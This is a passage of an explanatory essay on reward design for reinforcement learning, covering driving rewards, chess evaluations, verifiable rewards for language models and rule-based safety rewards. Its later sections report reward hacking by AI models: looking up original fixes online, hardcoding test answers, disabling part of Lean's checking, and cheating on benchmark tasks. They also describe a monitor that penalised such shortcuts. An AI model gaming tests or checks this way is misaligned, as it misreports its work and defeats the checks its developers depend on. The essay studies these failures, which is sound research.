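A trip that is sure to end in a crash scores 29 points more than staying parked. Raising the collision penalty to 60 lowers that score to −11, below parking, but a car that crashed on nine trips out of ten would still average +1, more than parking. For parking to score higher than a car that crashes once in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 1.1 million points. The penalty needed also depends on the trip's length. With a penalty of 60, a crash halfway through a 20-kilometre trip scores about +39.

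An engineer who set the crash penalty at a million might get a car that never moves. An untrained policy crashes nearly every time it sets off, so training would quickly teach it to stay still.

### Checks on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) made this comparison with other researchers' published rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its training problem. They then applied eight checks.

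| Problem to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The reward includes hints on how to drive | 13 of 19 papers, arguably 15 |
| It contradicts a preference everyone shares | 7 of 9 score a crash above staying parked |
| It tolerates too much risk | All 9 |
| A policy can learn to exploit a loophole | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| It omits an outcome people care about | No count; passenger comfort is their example |
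| Two features measure the same outcome | No count; collision and repair costs are their example |
| The designer tuned it by trial and error | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The risk check asks how often a car could crash and still score as well as one that stays parked. One published reward, which Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, quotes in lecture slides, gives +1 for getting through an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. It passes the parked-car test. But ten successful crossings pay for one collision, so a car that crashed on one crossing in eleven would roughly break even. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 before parking scored better. (One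 of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

These results mean that the total reward is a poor measure of whether a car is fit for the road, and that the nine rewards provide too little incentive to give up speed for safety when the two conflict. This does not imply that policies trained on them would crash on purpose, since arriving safely scores even higher.

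The hints in the first row of the table are known as reward shaping, which gives extra reward for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results. Designers rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, for not changing lanes and, in one case, for steering straight at all times. These rewards encode knowledge of how to drive that an expert system would have held as rules, and they have the same exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a car rewarded for lane-keeping as well as safety may end up following a slow vehicle indefinitely.

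The popular Roach reward went further by including a rule-based driver. Handwritten rules set the desired speed, position and direction at each moment, and the car earned points for matching them. The desired speed at a red light was zero, so a stationary car received the full speed reward at every step. Lights in the simulator stayed red for a long time and green only briefly. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red.

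They replaced this reward with a much simpler one:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completes in step $t$. Each factor $p_t$ is normally 1 and falls below 1 during a minor violation such as speeding. A major violation ends the drive, and $T$ subtracts 1 more point for a collision or running a red light. A route is worth at most 100 points, so the car earns nothing by waiting.

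Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards at two batch sizes, meaning the number of driving samples used for each policy update. With 256 samples, Roach's reward produced a driving score of 34 and the simple reward produced 21, so the hints helped. With 1,024 samples, the score fell to 2 with Roach's reward and rose to 38 with the simple one. Large batches matter because they let researchers train on far more data, and the simple reward reached a score of 64 after training on 300 million samples. A planner made of handwritten rules still scored higher, at 73, although it had information about upcoming hazards that a real car would lack.

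The simple reward fails the parked-car test too. A crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points against 0 for staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small on purpose, so that a policy that could not yet drive would not learn to stand still. This makes sense for training, but it is a reason to judge the finished car by some other measure. Knox and colleagues similarly recommended writing down the true reward separately and, if a low collision penalty is needed early on, raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

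### Tuning by trial and error

Most of the designers who answered Knox's letters had used the same method. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, trained a policy, watched it, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then studied the method's effects in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

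The agent has 200 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The two rankings correlated at only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also compared four algorithms on 107 functions written by experts and got correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. One function produced about 232,000 fed steps over all of training with one algorithm and 107 steps with another.

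The first result may be partly due to the discount factor, which was one of the settings. It controls how much later rewards count, and changing it can change which policy is best. The comparison between algorithms is less open to this objection, and its results were nearly as bad. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one algorithm learn is partly fitting the reward to that algorithm.

In the second half of the study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. About half of them (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easier layouts,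 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a demanding test, because participants were only asked to make one combination work.

The rewards were wrong mainly because 83% of the experts scored each situation by how good it seemed in itself. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for only thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, and 1 for neither. These numbers rank the situations almost reasonably, but the algorithm adds them up over time. An agent that stayed by the water could collect 0.3 at most steps, while walking to the food risked a run of −1s if thirst returned on the way. The best policy under these rewards was to keep drinking and never eat. MYCIN's physicians had similarly judged the strength of one rule at a time, and the program combined their numbers.

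### How people state what they want

Choosing the better of two drives is easier than pricing a collision, and designers can use such choices to check their weights. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. An expert ranks pairs of recorded behaviours. If the reward's totals agree with the expert on $P$ pairs and disagree on $Q$, then without ties the coefficient is

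$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

so agreement on 12 pairs out of 15 gives 0.6.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. All of them could see the total reward their weights gave each clip in 15 pairs that an expert had ranked, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for policies trained on the other five's. The groups were so small that the size of the gain is very uncertain. Tuning clearly took work either way, since people adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers then trained a reward model directly on preferences, which removes the tuning. Their tuning study had assumed that the eight features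 covered everything that mattered.

People with no training in AI wrote rewards better than one might expect from the results of Booth's experts. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of simple robot tasks. The participants specified each behaviour once as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by writing a table of scores. They got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals. Many listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. A second group, whose videos marked when such facts stopped being true, got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In the main study, rewards took nearly twice as long to write as goals and required more mental effort.

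These tasks involved six or seven facts and no chance events, and the robot could not get stuck in a loop. That ruled out many of the mistakes the experts had made, which came from rewards adding up over repeated steps.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can write the features and weights as a short program. The best-known system, Eureka, had GPT-4 write a batch of candidate reward functions, trained a policy on each, and gave the results back to GPT-4 for the next batch. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka reached the level of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, but notes the drawback that every round takes full training runs.

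Eureka uses a human-written measure of success to pick the best candidate reward function. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that writing this measure can also be hard. Their system has language models derive the measure from a description of the task. The system did as well as Eureka or better, but its average candidate failed, so finding a good one took repeated runs.

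In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested how much a person still contributes to reward design. Their only instruction for a racing game was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". GPT-4o wrote the reward terms and weights, and another model compared the resulting drivers using race data and video. After each of four rounds, a person commented on the best driver. In all ten runs, the final driver stayed within limits on contact with other cars and time off the track. Three of the ten beat GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained with a reward that experts had refined over years of work on the game. When a language model supplied the comments instead, only three of ten runs stayed within the limits.

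The person only had to say what was wrong with a driver on the screen, not describe good sportsmanship in advance. Davis had designed TEIRESIAS around the same difference. The weights remained a weak point. When Ma and colleagues refitted the weights of the generated rewards to match the best one, their correlation with it rose to nearly 1. GPT-4o's rewards therefore had much the same terms and differed mainly in their weights. Newer models may choose weights better, but those weights would still be guesses, because nobody has stated how much each term should count against the others.

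### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

If a policy needs hints to learn, there is a safe way to add them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to hints that lacked a particular form. To use that form, the designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number, and adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

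$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential equal to minus the number of blocks to the destination, driving from three blocks away to two earns (−2) − (−3) = 1 and driving back earns −1, so a round trip earns nothing. A cruder hint, one of Knox's examples, gives 1 for each move towards the goal and nothing for any other move, so its best policy is to shuttle back and forth forever.

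Over a whole drive of $n$ steps the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends only on the starting point, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added hint may make a worse policy score highest.

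The designer must still supply a true reward that ranks outcomes correctly. If that reward ranks a crash above parking, adding the hints won't change the ranking. The designer also needs a potential that helps, and the guarantee covers the best possible policy, not the one an algorithm reaches in limited training. None of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues examined closely used a recognised safe method. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also notes that most successful robot learning has relied on direct hints without the guarantee.

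### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward is wrong somewhere and treats it as evidence of what the designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward that works on a map of grass and dirt. The robot must then cross a map that also contains lava, which the designer had not thought about.

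The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(\tilde{\xi}; w)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the written weights and $w$ is a guess at the intended ones. $\tilde{\xi}$ is the route the robot would take on the designer's map if it followed the written weights, $R$ is the reward for that route under the guess, and $\beta$ is the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each guess given the written weights. Since the designer's map had no lava, guesses that make lava deadly and guesses that make it harmless explain the written weights equally well.

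The robot then plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one way to do this, which is to choose the plan with the best worst case. If a shortcut through lava saves 4 points and the plausible values of lava run from −10 to +1, the shortcut's worst case is −6, so the robot goes around.

For this to work, the designer has to record which environments the reward was written for, and the robot's sensors have to distinguish lava from dirt. A cautious robot would also avoid a harmless new surface, just as it avoids lava. The warnings that Compton's group added to ripple-down rules had the same drawback, but a pathologist could dismiss a needless warning at a glance, which a robot on its own cannot do. Booth and colleagues found support for the basic premise, since their experts often wrote rewards that were right for some layouts and wrong for others.

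Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same inference to make the writing easier. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner's group let them write a separate reward for each environment, then looked for the common reward that best explained them all:

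$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w)$$

In studies with a grid world and a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects, people took 51.4% less time on average when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one reward for all of them. The gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% smaller in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and it largely disappeared otherwise.

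This resembles ripple-down rules, in that people state their knowledge about one situation at a time and the program works out how the pieces fit together. The designer still has to choose the features and find environments that cover what the robot will meet. The product in the formula also assumes that the designer's separate attempts are independent given the true reward, so a mistake repeated in all of them would count as strong evidence. In the grid-world study, participants saw the behaviour they were supposed to produce, but a real designer may have to work that out too.

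### The old difficulties in numeric rewards

Interaction is the most obvious of the four difficulties here. The effect of a collision penalty depends on the reward for progress, the length of the trip, and how often the penalty and the reward each occur. Like XCON's maintainers, a reward designer has to predict the effects of a change, in this case on a policy's behavior after thousands of updates. Potential-based shaping removes the interaction between hints and outcomes, but not the one between progress and safety.

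Reward design has a narrower version of the elicitation problem in expert systems. People could recognise a bad drive and rank two clips, but had trouble turning those judgements into numbers, so methods that work from rankings or comments use knowledge in a form people can give. These methods help less when the reward leaves something out. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' division of faulty rewards into, roughly, misweighting (wrong weights), ontological errors (features that stand in badly for what the designer cares about) and scope errors (measurements that cover too little of the situation). Better tuning can fix only the wrong weights. Inverse reward design can make a robot careful around something its designer left out, but it cannot determine whether that thing is dangerous.

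There is little direct evidence on upkeep, because these are research projects and nobody has reported maintaining one driving reward for years, the way Digital maintained XCON's rules. The results on algorithms and batch sizes suggest that reward designers, unlike XCON's maintainers, may have to retune the weights after a change in the training method, even if the roads and people's wishes have not changed.

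## Chess, mathematics and code: a short exact reward with the rest learned

Driving rewards are long because no single fact about a trip determines whether it went well. In chess, the result is enough, and the rules determine who has won. A designer can reward only the result and let the program learn which positions are promising and which moves are worth considering. Developers now train language models in much the same way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

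### Evaluations and results in chess

A chess program can rarely calculate to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to score each position it reaches. The score is an estimate of who is winning, whereas the reward is the result of the game.

For decades people wrote chess evaluations by hand. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an evaluation with thousands of features. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, count this evaluation among the reasons for the victory. Stockfish, an open-source program that won the computer championship in 2016, had a similar evaluation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list some of its features: the pieces left on the board, how freely they can move, the pawn structure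 and the safety of the king. The program added up the weighted features, as a hand-written driving reward does. Its developers set the weights, such as how many pawns a safe king is worth, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, had no such hand-picked features. They gave it the rules of chess and scored each finished game as $z = 1$ for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Starting from random moves, it played against itself while a neural network learned to make two predictions from a position: the result, $v$, and a probability for each move, $p$. Training adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

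$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network rates a position at +0.8 and the player goes on to lose, the penalty is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, while a rating of −0.5 would have given a penalty of 0.25. Nobody has to explain what was wrong with the position. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards $\pi$, the probabilities the program arrived at after looking ahead. The third discourages extreme parameter values.

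AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the training games. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which may not have suited it, so the exact margin is weak evidence of how much stronger AlphaZero was. The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules, without new features from experts in either game, which is better evidence about knowledge acquisition than the match result.

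AlphaZero therefore learned its evaluation, but its designers still wrote the reward by hand, as three numbers for a win, a draw and a loss. A program can learn its own evaluation because the results of games correct it, but nothing in training can correct a wrong reward. In a driving reward, the counterpart of an evaluation is a hint such as staying in the centre of the lane.

### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

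Stockfish's developers kept improving the program after its defeat. Stockfish 11, the last version to rely on the hand-written evaluation alone, was 150 Elo points stronger than the one that had lost to AlphaZero. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64% against the weaker player.)

On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two test matches between versions of the program with the network and with the old evaluation. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network scored 63% of the available points, a gain of 93 Elo. In 40,000 slower games, the gain was 89 Elo. Stockfish 12, released soon afterwards, used the network by default, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the total gain over the previous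 version at about 130 Elo.

The developers trained this network on the evaluations that a chess program gave to millions of positions after searching some moves ahead, whereas AlphaZero's network had learned from game results alone. Searching usually makes an evaluation more accurate, and the network learned to estimate the result without the search. For Stockfish 14 they added billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

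The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for three years in case it proved useful to the network, then deleted it in July 2023. In their note on the change, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called it "probably the best of its class". But it took up about a quarter of the code, and by then the program used it only when one side was far ahead in material. Removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo points, which the developers thought was worth it to avoid maintaining the old code. *SF wiki exploration* quotes project documentation that puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

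People still contribute chess knowledge by suggesting new inputs for the network. In January 2026, Stockfish 18 added inputs showing which pieces are under threat and, together with other changes, gained up to 46 rating points. Stockfish 19 dropped some of these inputs as redundant, added others for pairs of pawns, and gained up to 44 more. A contributor who suggests such an input doesn't have to specify how much a threatened knight matters, because the network learns that. Thousands of test games then show whether the input helped.

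### DeepSeek-R1: a correct answer in the right format

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this design to a language model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a model that had learned only to continue text and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it worked solutions. They called the result R1-Zero. Its reward was

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

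For a mathematics problem, the accuracy part compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, a computer ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The format part required the model to write its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. The two parts had equal weight, and neither specified how the model should reason.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm judged each answer against the rest of its group:

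$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the 16 rewards vary. A positive $A_i$ makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, with 1 point for being correct. Then $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs problems that the model sometimes solves.

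Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, so this reward scored about 5.3 million answers without anyone reading them. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternative approaches, although the reward gave no points for any of this.

DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for these problems because its researchers had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. A reward model can give a bad answer a high score because it resembles answers that people preferred, and a policy that writes millions of answers has many chances to produce such an answer. Comparing each answer with a known number leaves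 the policy far less to exploit.

The short reward did not penalize R1-Zero for reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text. For general requests, DeepSeek also used reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In the final stage of training, it used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

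### Why there is so little to ask an expert

MYCIN's builders had to ask physicians how they reached their conclusions, and the physicians often could not say. But a person who writes a problem for R1-Zero only has to supply the answer. The check is the same however the model found its solution, so nobody needs to describe or anticipate the possible methods.

The check also stays short as the subject grows. XCON needed more rules whenever Digital sold more products, but comparing two numbers works for new kinds of equations as well as old ones, and last year's answers remain correct. The weights also need little thought. If each part of R1-Zero's reward is worth 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores as much as a right answer in the wrong format, but this does little harm because the model can easily get both parts right. Weights were hard to choose in driving because progress and safety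 conflict.

These systems still need a source of expertise. AlphaZero developed its own by playing. R1-Zero's starting model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including much mathematics and code written by people. DeepSeek's researchers thought this model already had much of the potential and that further training brought it out. They didn't have to interview mathematicians because the model could learn from the large amount mathematicians had already written.

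### Proof checkers and software tests

A model that reasons badly but reaches the right number gets the full accuracy reward. A proof checker prevents this by rejecting any proof with a step that doesn't follow from what came before. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) traces how DeepSeek built its theorem provers on this check, using Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. The first version learned from artificially generated proofs. Version 1.5 added reinforcement learning, with the reward based on whether Lean accepted the proof, and version 2 put more emphasis on breaking a problem into smaller goals.

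Someone still has to state the theorem in Lean. If the formal statement is weaker than the mathematician intended, Lean will accept a valid proof of it, even though that proof doesn't establish the intended theorem.

For software, the usual check is a set of tests, small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. Programmers already write tests for their own projects, so AI developers have a large supply. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba builds tasks from changes that programmers made on the code-sharing site GitHub to fix reported problems. An automated process separates each fix from its tests and restores the code to its earlier state. The policy receives the report and the old code, and earns the reward if its own fix passes the tests. Before using a task, the team confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the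 programmers' fix.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese language model, describes more than 10,000 such tasks in nine programming languages. Much of the knowledge in these tasks was already explicit, as it was in the procedures that banks turned into business rules.

### What the tests get wrong

Programmers write tests to protect their own project, and these can reject a correct solution written by someone else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 500 tasks that are graded by such tests and that engineers had already screened once. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The auditors had picked the tasks most likely to be faulty, but the flawed ones still amount to 16% of the full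 set. One task's tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed. Such tests would penalise correct work if used as a reward.

Tests can also accept wrong solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 solutions that had passed their tests and entered the training data of an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix in a situation that the problem report described. An AI reviewer judged about half of these differences harmless and 6.9% of the 873 solutions wrong. Reviews by other models gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person labelled the cases. One wrong solution checked for the random numbers used in the tests and looked up the expected answers in a table.

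The Qwen team attributed part of the trouble to knowledge that is missing from the written task, such as a project's conventions or its programmers' spoken agreements. They added that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out. Eliciting knowledge is therefore still a problem in software, though a smaller one than when a knowledge engineer had to get all the rules from a specialist.

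### Gaming the tests

Training makes these gaps more serious because it strengthens any behaviour that passes the tests. The Qwen team measured this effect on Qwen-Turbo, which could pass by finding the fault in the code or by taking a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. In one version of the training, passing the tests was enough to earn the full reward. In another, a monitor also checked the commands the model ran, the files it opened and its network use, and the team reduced the reward when the behaviour looked suspicious. The table gives averages over three sets of tasks.

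| Outcome | Trained on tests alone | Trained with tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained on tests alone had more passes in total, but about two in five of them involved a shortcut. These figures probably make the monitored model look somewhat better than it is. The same monitor applied the penalty and counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed would be counted as a legitimate pass.

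The monitor used a list of suspicious patterns, each with the evidence to look for and how to respond. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the recurring ones went onto the list. The list is in effect a small rule base, but it needs upkeep because the policy itself keeps changing, a reason that did not apply to XCON's rules.

The team concluded that no fixed reward function can remain effective as policies become more capable. This claim is too general, since the result of a chess game has not become a worse reward as programs have improved. It is more convincing for tests, which only approximate what a programmer wanted. Proof checkers are closer to chess, but the software around them can have flaws. In one benchmark task that Rajan examined, an attacking model got a Lean proof accepted by using a custom command that disabled part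 of Lean's own checking.

### Writing the tasks, and work that has no exact check

With an exact check, the work shifts from describing expertise to producing tasks. Each software task needs a clear description, a working copy of the project and adequate tests. Developers increasingly use AI for this work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that turn changes in software projects into training tasks. Other models then check whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour and require nothing that the description doesn't justify.

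Repairing weak tests is harder than finding them. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block wrong solutions, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix. Running each new test on the reference fix catches this mistake. With that safeguard, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions. Human repair is slow and incomplete. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another collection of coding tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, an AI model still found ways to cheat on 23.

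Most work has no exact check. Even in software, people want more than correct output. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, also lists efficiency, security and readability as goals, and ordinary tests are a poor measure of readability. DeepSeek's researchers named writing as a task where a dependable reward is hard to build. Treating meningitis would be another, because the specialists in MYCIN's evaluation often disagreed. For such work, developers often use rubrics, which again require somebody to specify what makes an answer good.

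## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: written features with fitted weights

Refusing a dangerous request is another task with no exact check. A good refusal is brief and does not lecture, and the model also has to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to steal a base in baseball. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI turned requirements like these into a reward by writing the features by hand and fitting the weights to data. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method in safety training since the launch of GPT-4.

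### From guidelines to yes-or-no statements

The usual alternative was to have people compare answers and train a reward model on their choices. For safety, those people needed written instructions, and any gap in the instructions affected the data. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Correcting such a mistake often meant relabelling the data. An earlier method, Constitutional AI, used a language model to compare answers, but its principles were general, such as choosing the less harmful response, so what counted as harmful depended on the model.

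Mu and colleagues started from two documents. The first sorted requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The second assigned each category one of three kinds of response. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal, for someone who talks about self-harm, acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but does not provide methods of self-harm. The third response is to comply. Several categories cover only safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a request to classify a hateful text rather than write one.

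The researchers split these guidelines into 21 propositions, each a yes-or-no statement about an answer. The propositions include that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's request or morals, and that it contains disallowed content. A grader reads the conversation and one proposition, with a few worked examples, and must answer "yes" or "no". The feature is the probability the grader gives to "yes", so a doubtful case might count as 0.6 instead of 1.

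Rules then combine the propositions into five classes, from an ideal answer down to one with disallowed content. The program calculates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescales the five results to add up to 1. Multiplying treats the judgements as independent, the same assumption that caused trouble for MYCIN's certainty factors. With the classes included, the reward had 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer.

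### Fitting the weights to a ranking

The features enter a weighted sum, which the researchers added to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the answer, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight. $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness, in conversations without unsafe requests. The design therefore combines hand-written and learned parts in two ways. People wrote the features but a program fitted their weights, and the total reward adds the written safety rules to a general standard of helpfulness that nobody wrote down.

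To fit the weights, the researchers needed answers in a known order of quality. A language model wrote four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and one answer that gave the user what they had asked for. Since the researchers had specified the flaws in advance, the written rules determined the ranking and nobody had to label it. The program then chose the weights that minimised the hinge loss:

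$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_a,\,c_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, and $c_a$ is the better answer in each. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point, and it grows as the lead shrinks or reverses.

Suppose a user asks for malicious code, and the reward has only three features, each either 0 or 1. Answer A is a brief refusal, B is a refusal with a lecture, and C is working code. The right order from best to worst is A, B, C, but the helpfulness model gives C the highest score.

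| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Total after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

With all weights at zero, the loss for comparing A with B is 1 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. The loss is 2.0 for A with C and 1.8 for B with C, so the average is 1.67. Weights of +1 for refusing, −1.5 for being judgmental and −2.5 for disallowed content produce the totals in the last column. The better answer in each pair now scores more than 1 point above the worse one, so the loss is zero.

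Many other weights would work equally well, because only the order and the minimum gap matter. People only have to say which answer should come first, not how much worse a lecture is than a missing apology. This is much easier than supplying the numbers MYCIN's physicians had to give, or deciding how many metres of progress a collision should cancel out.

Fitting also accounts for things an expert could hardly know, such as how the helpfulness model scores responses. If that model had given the malicious code 4.0 instead of 2.0, C would total 1.5 and outrank B, so the penalty for disallowed content would have to be larger. A program can refit the weights when the model changes. It also fits all the weights together, so two overlapping features don't each have to count in full. Because there were so few weights, fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind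 of response were enough.

### How accurately the grader read the propositions

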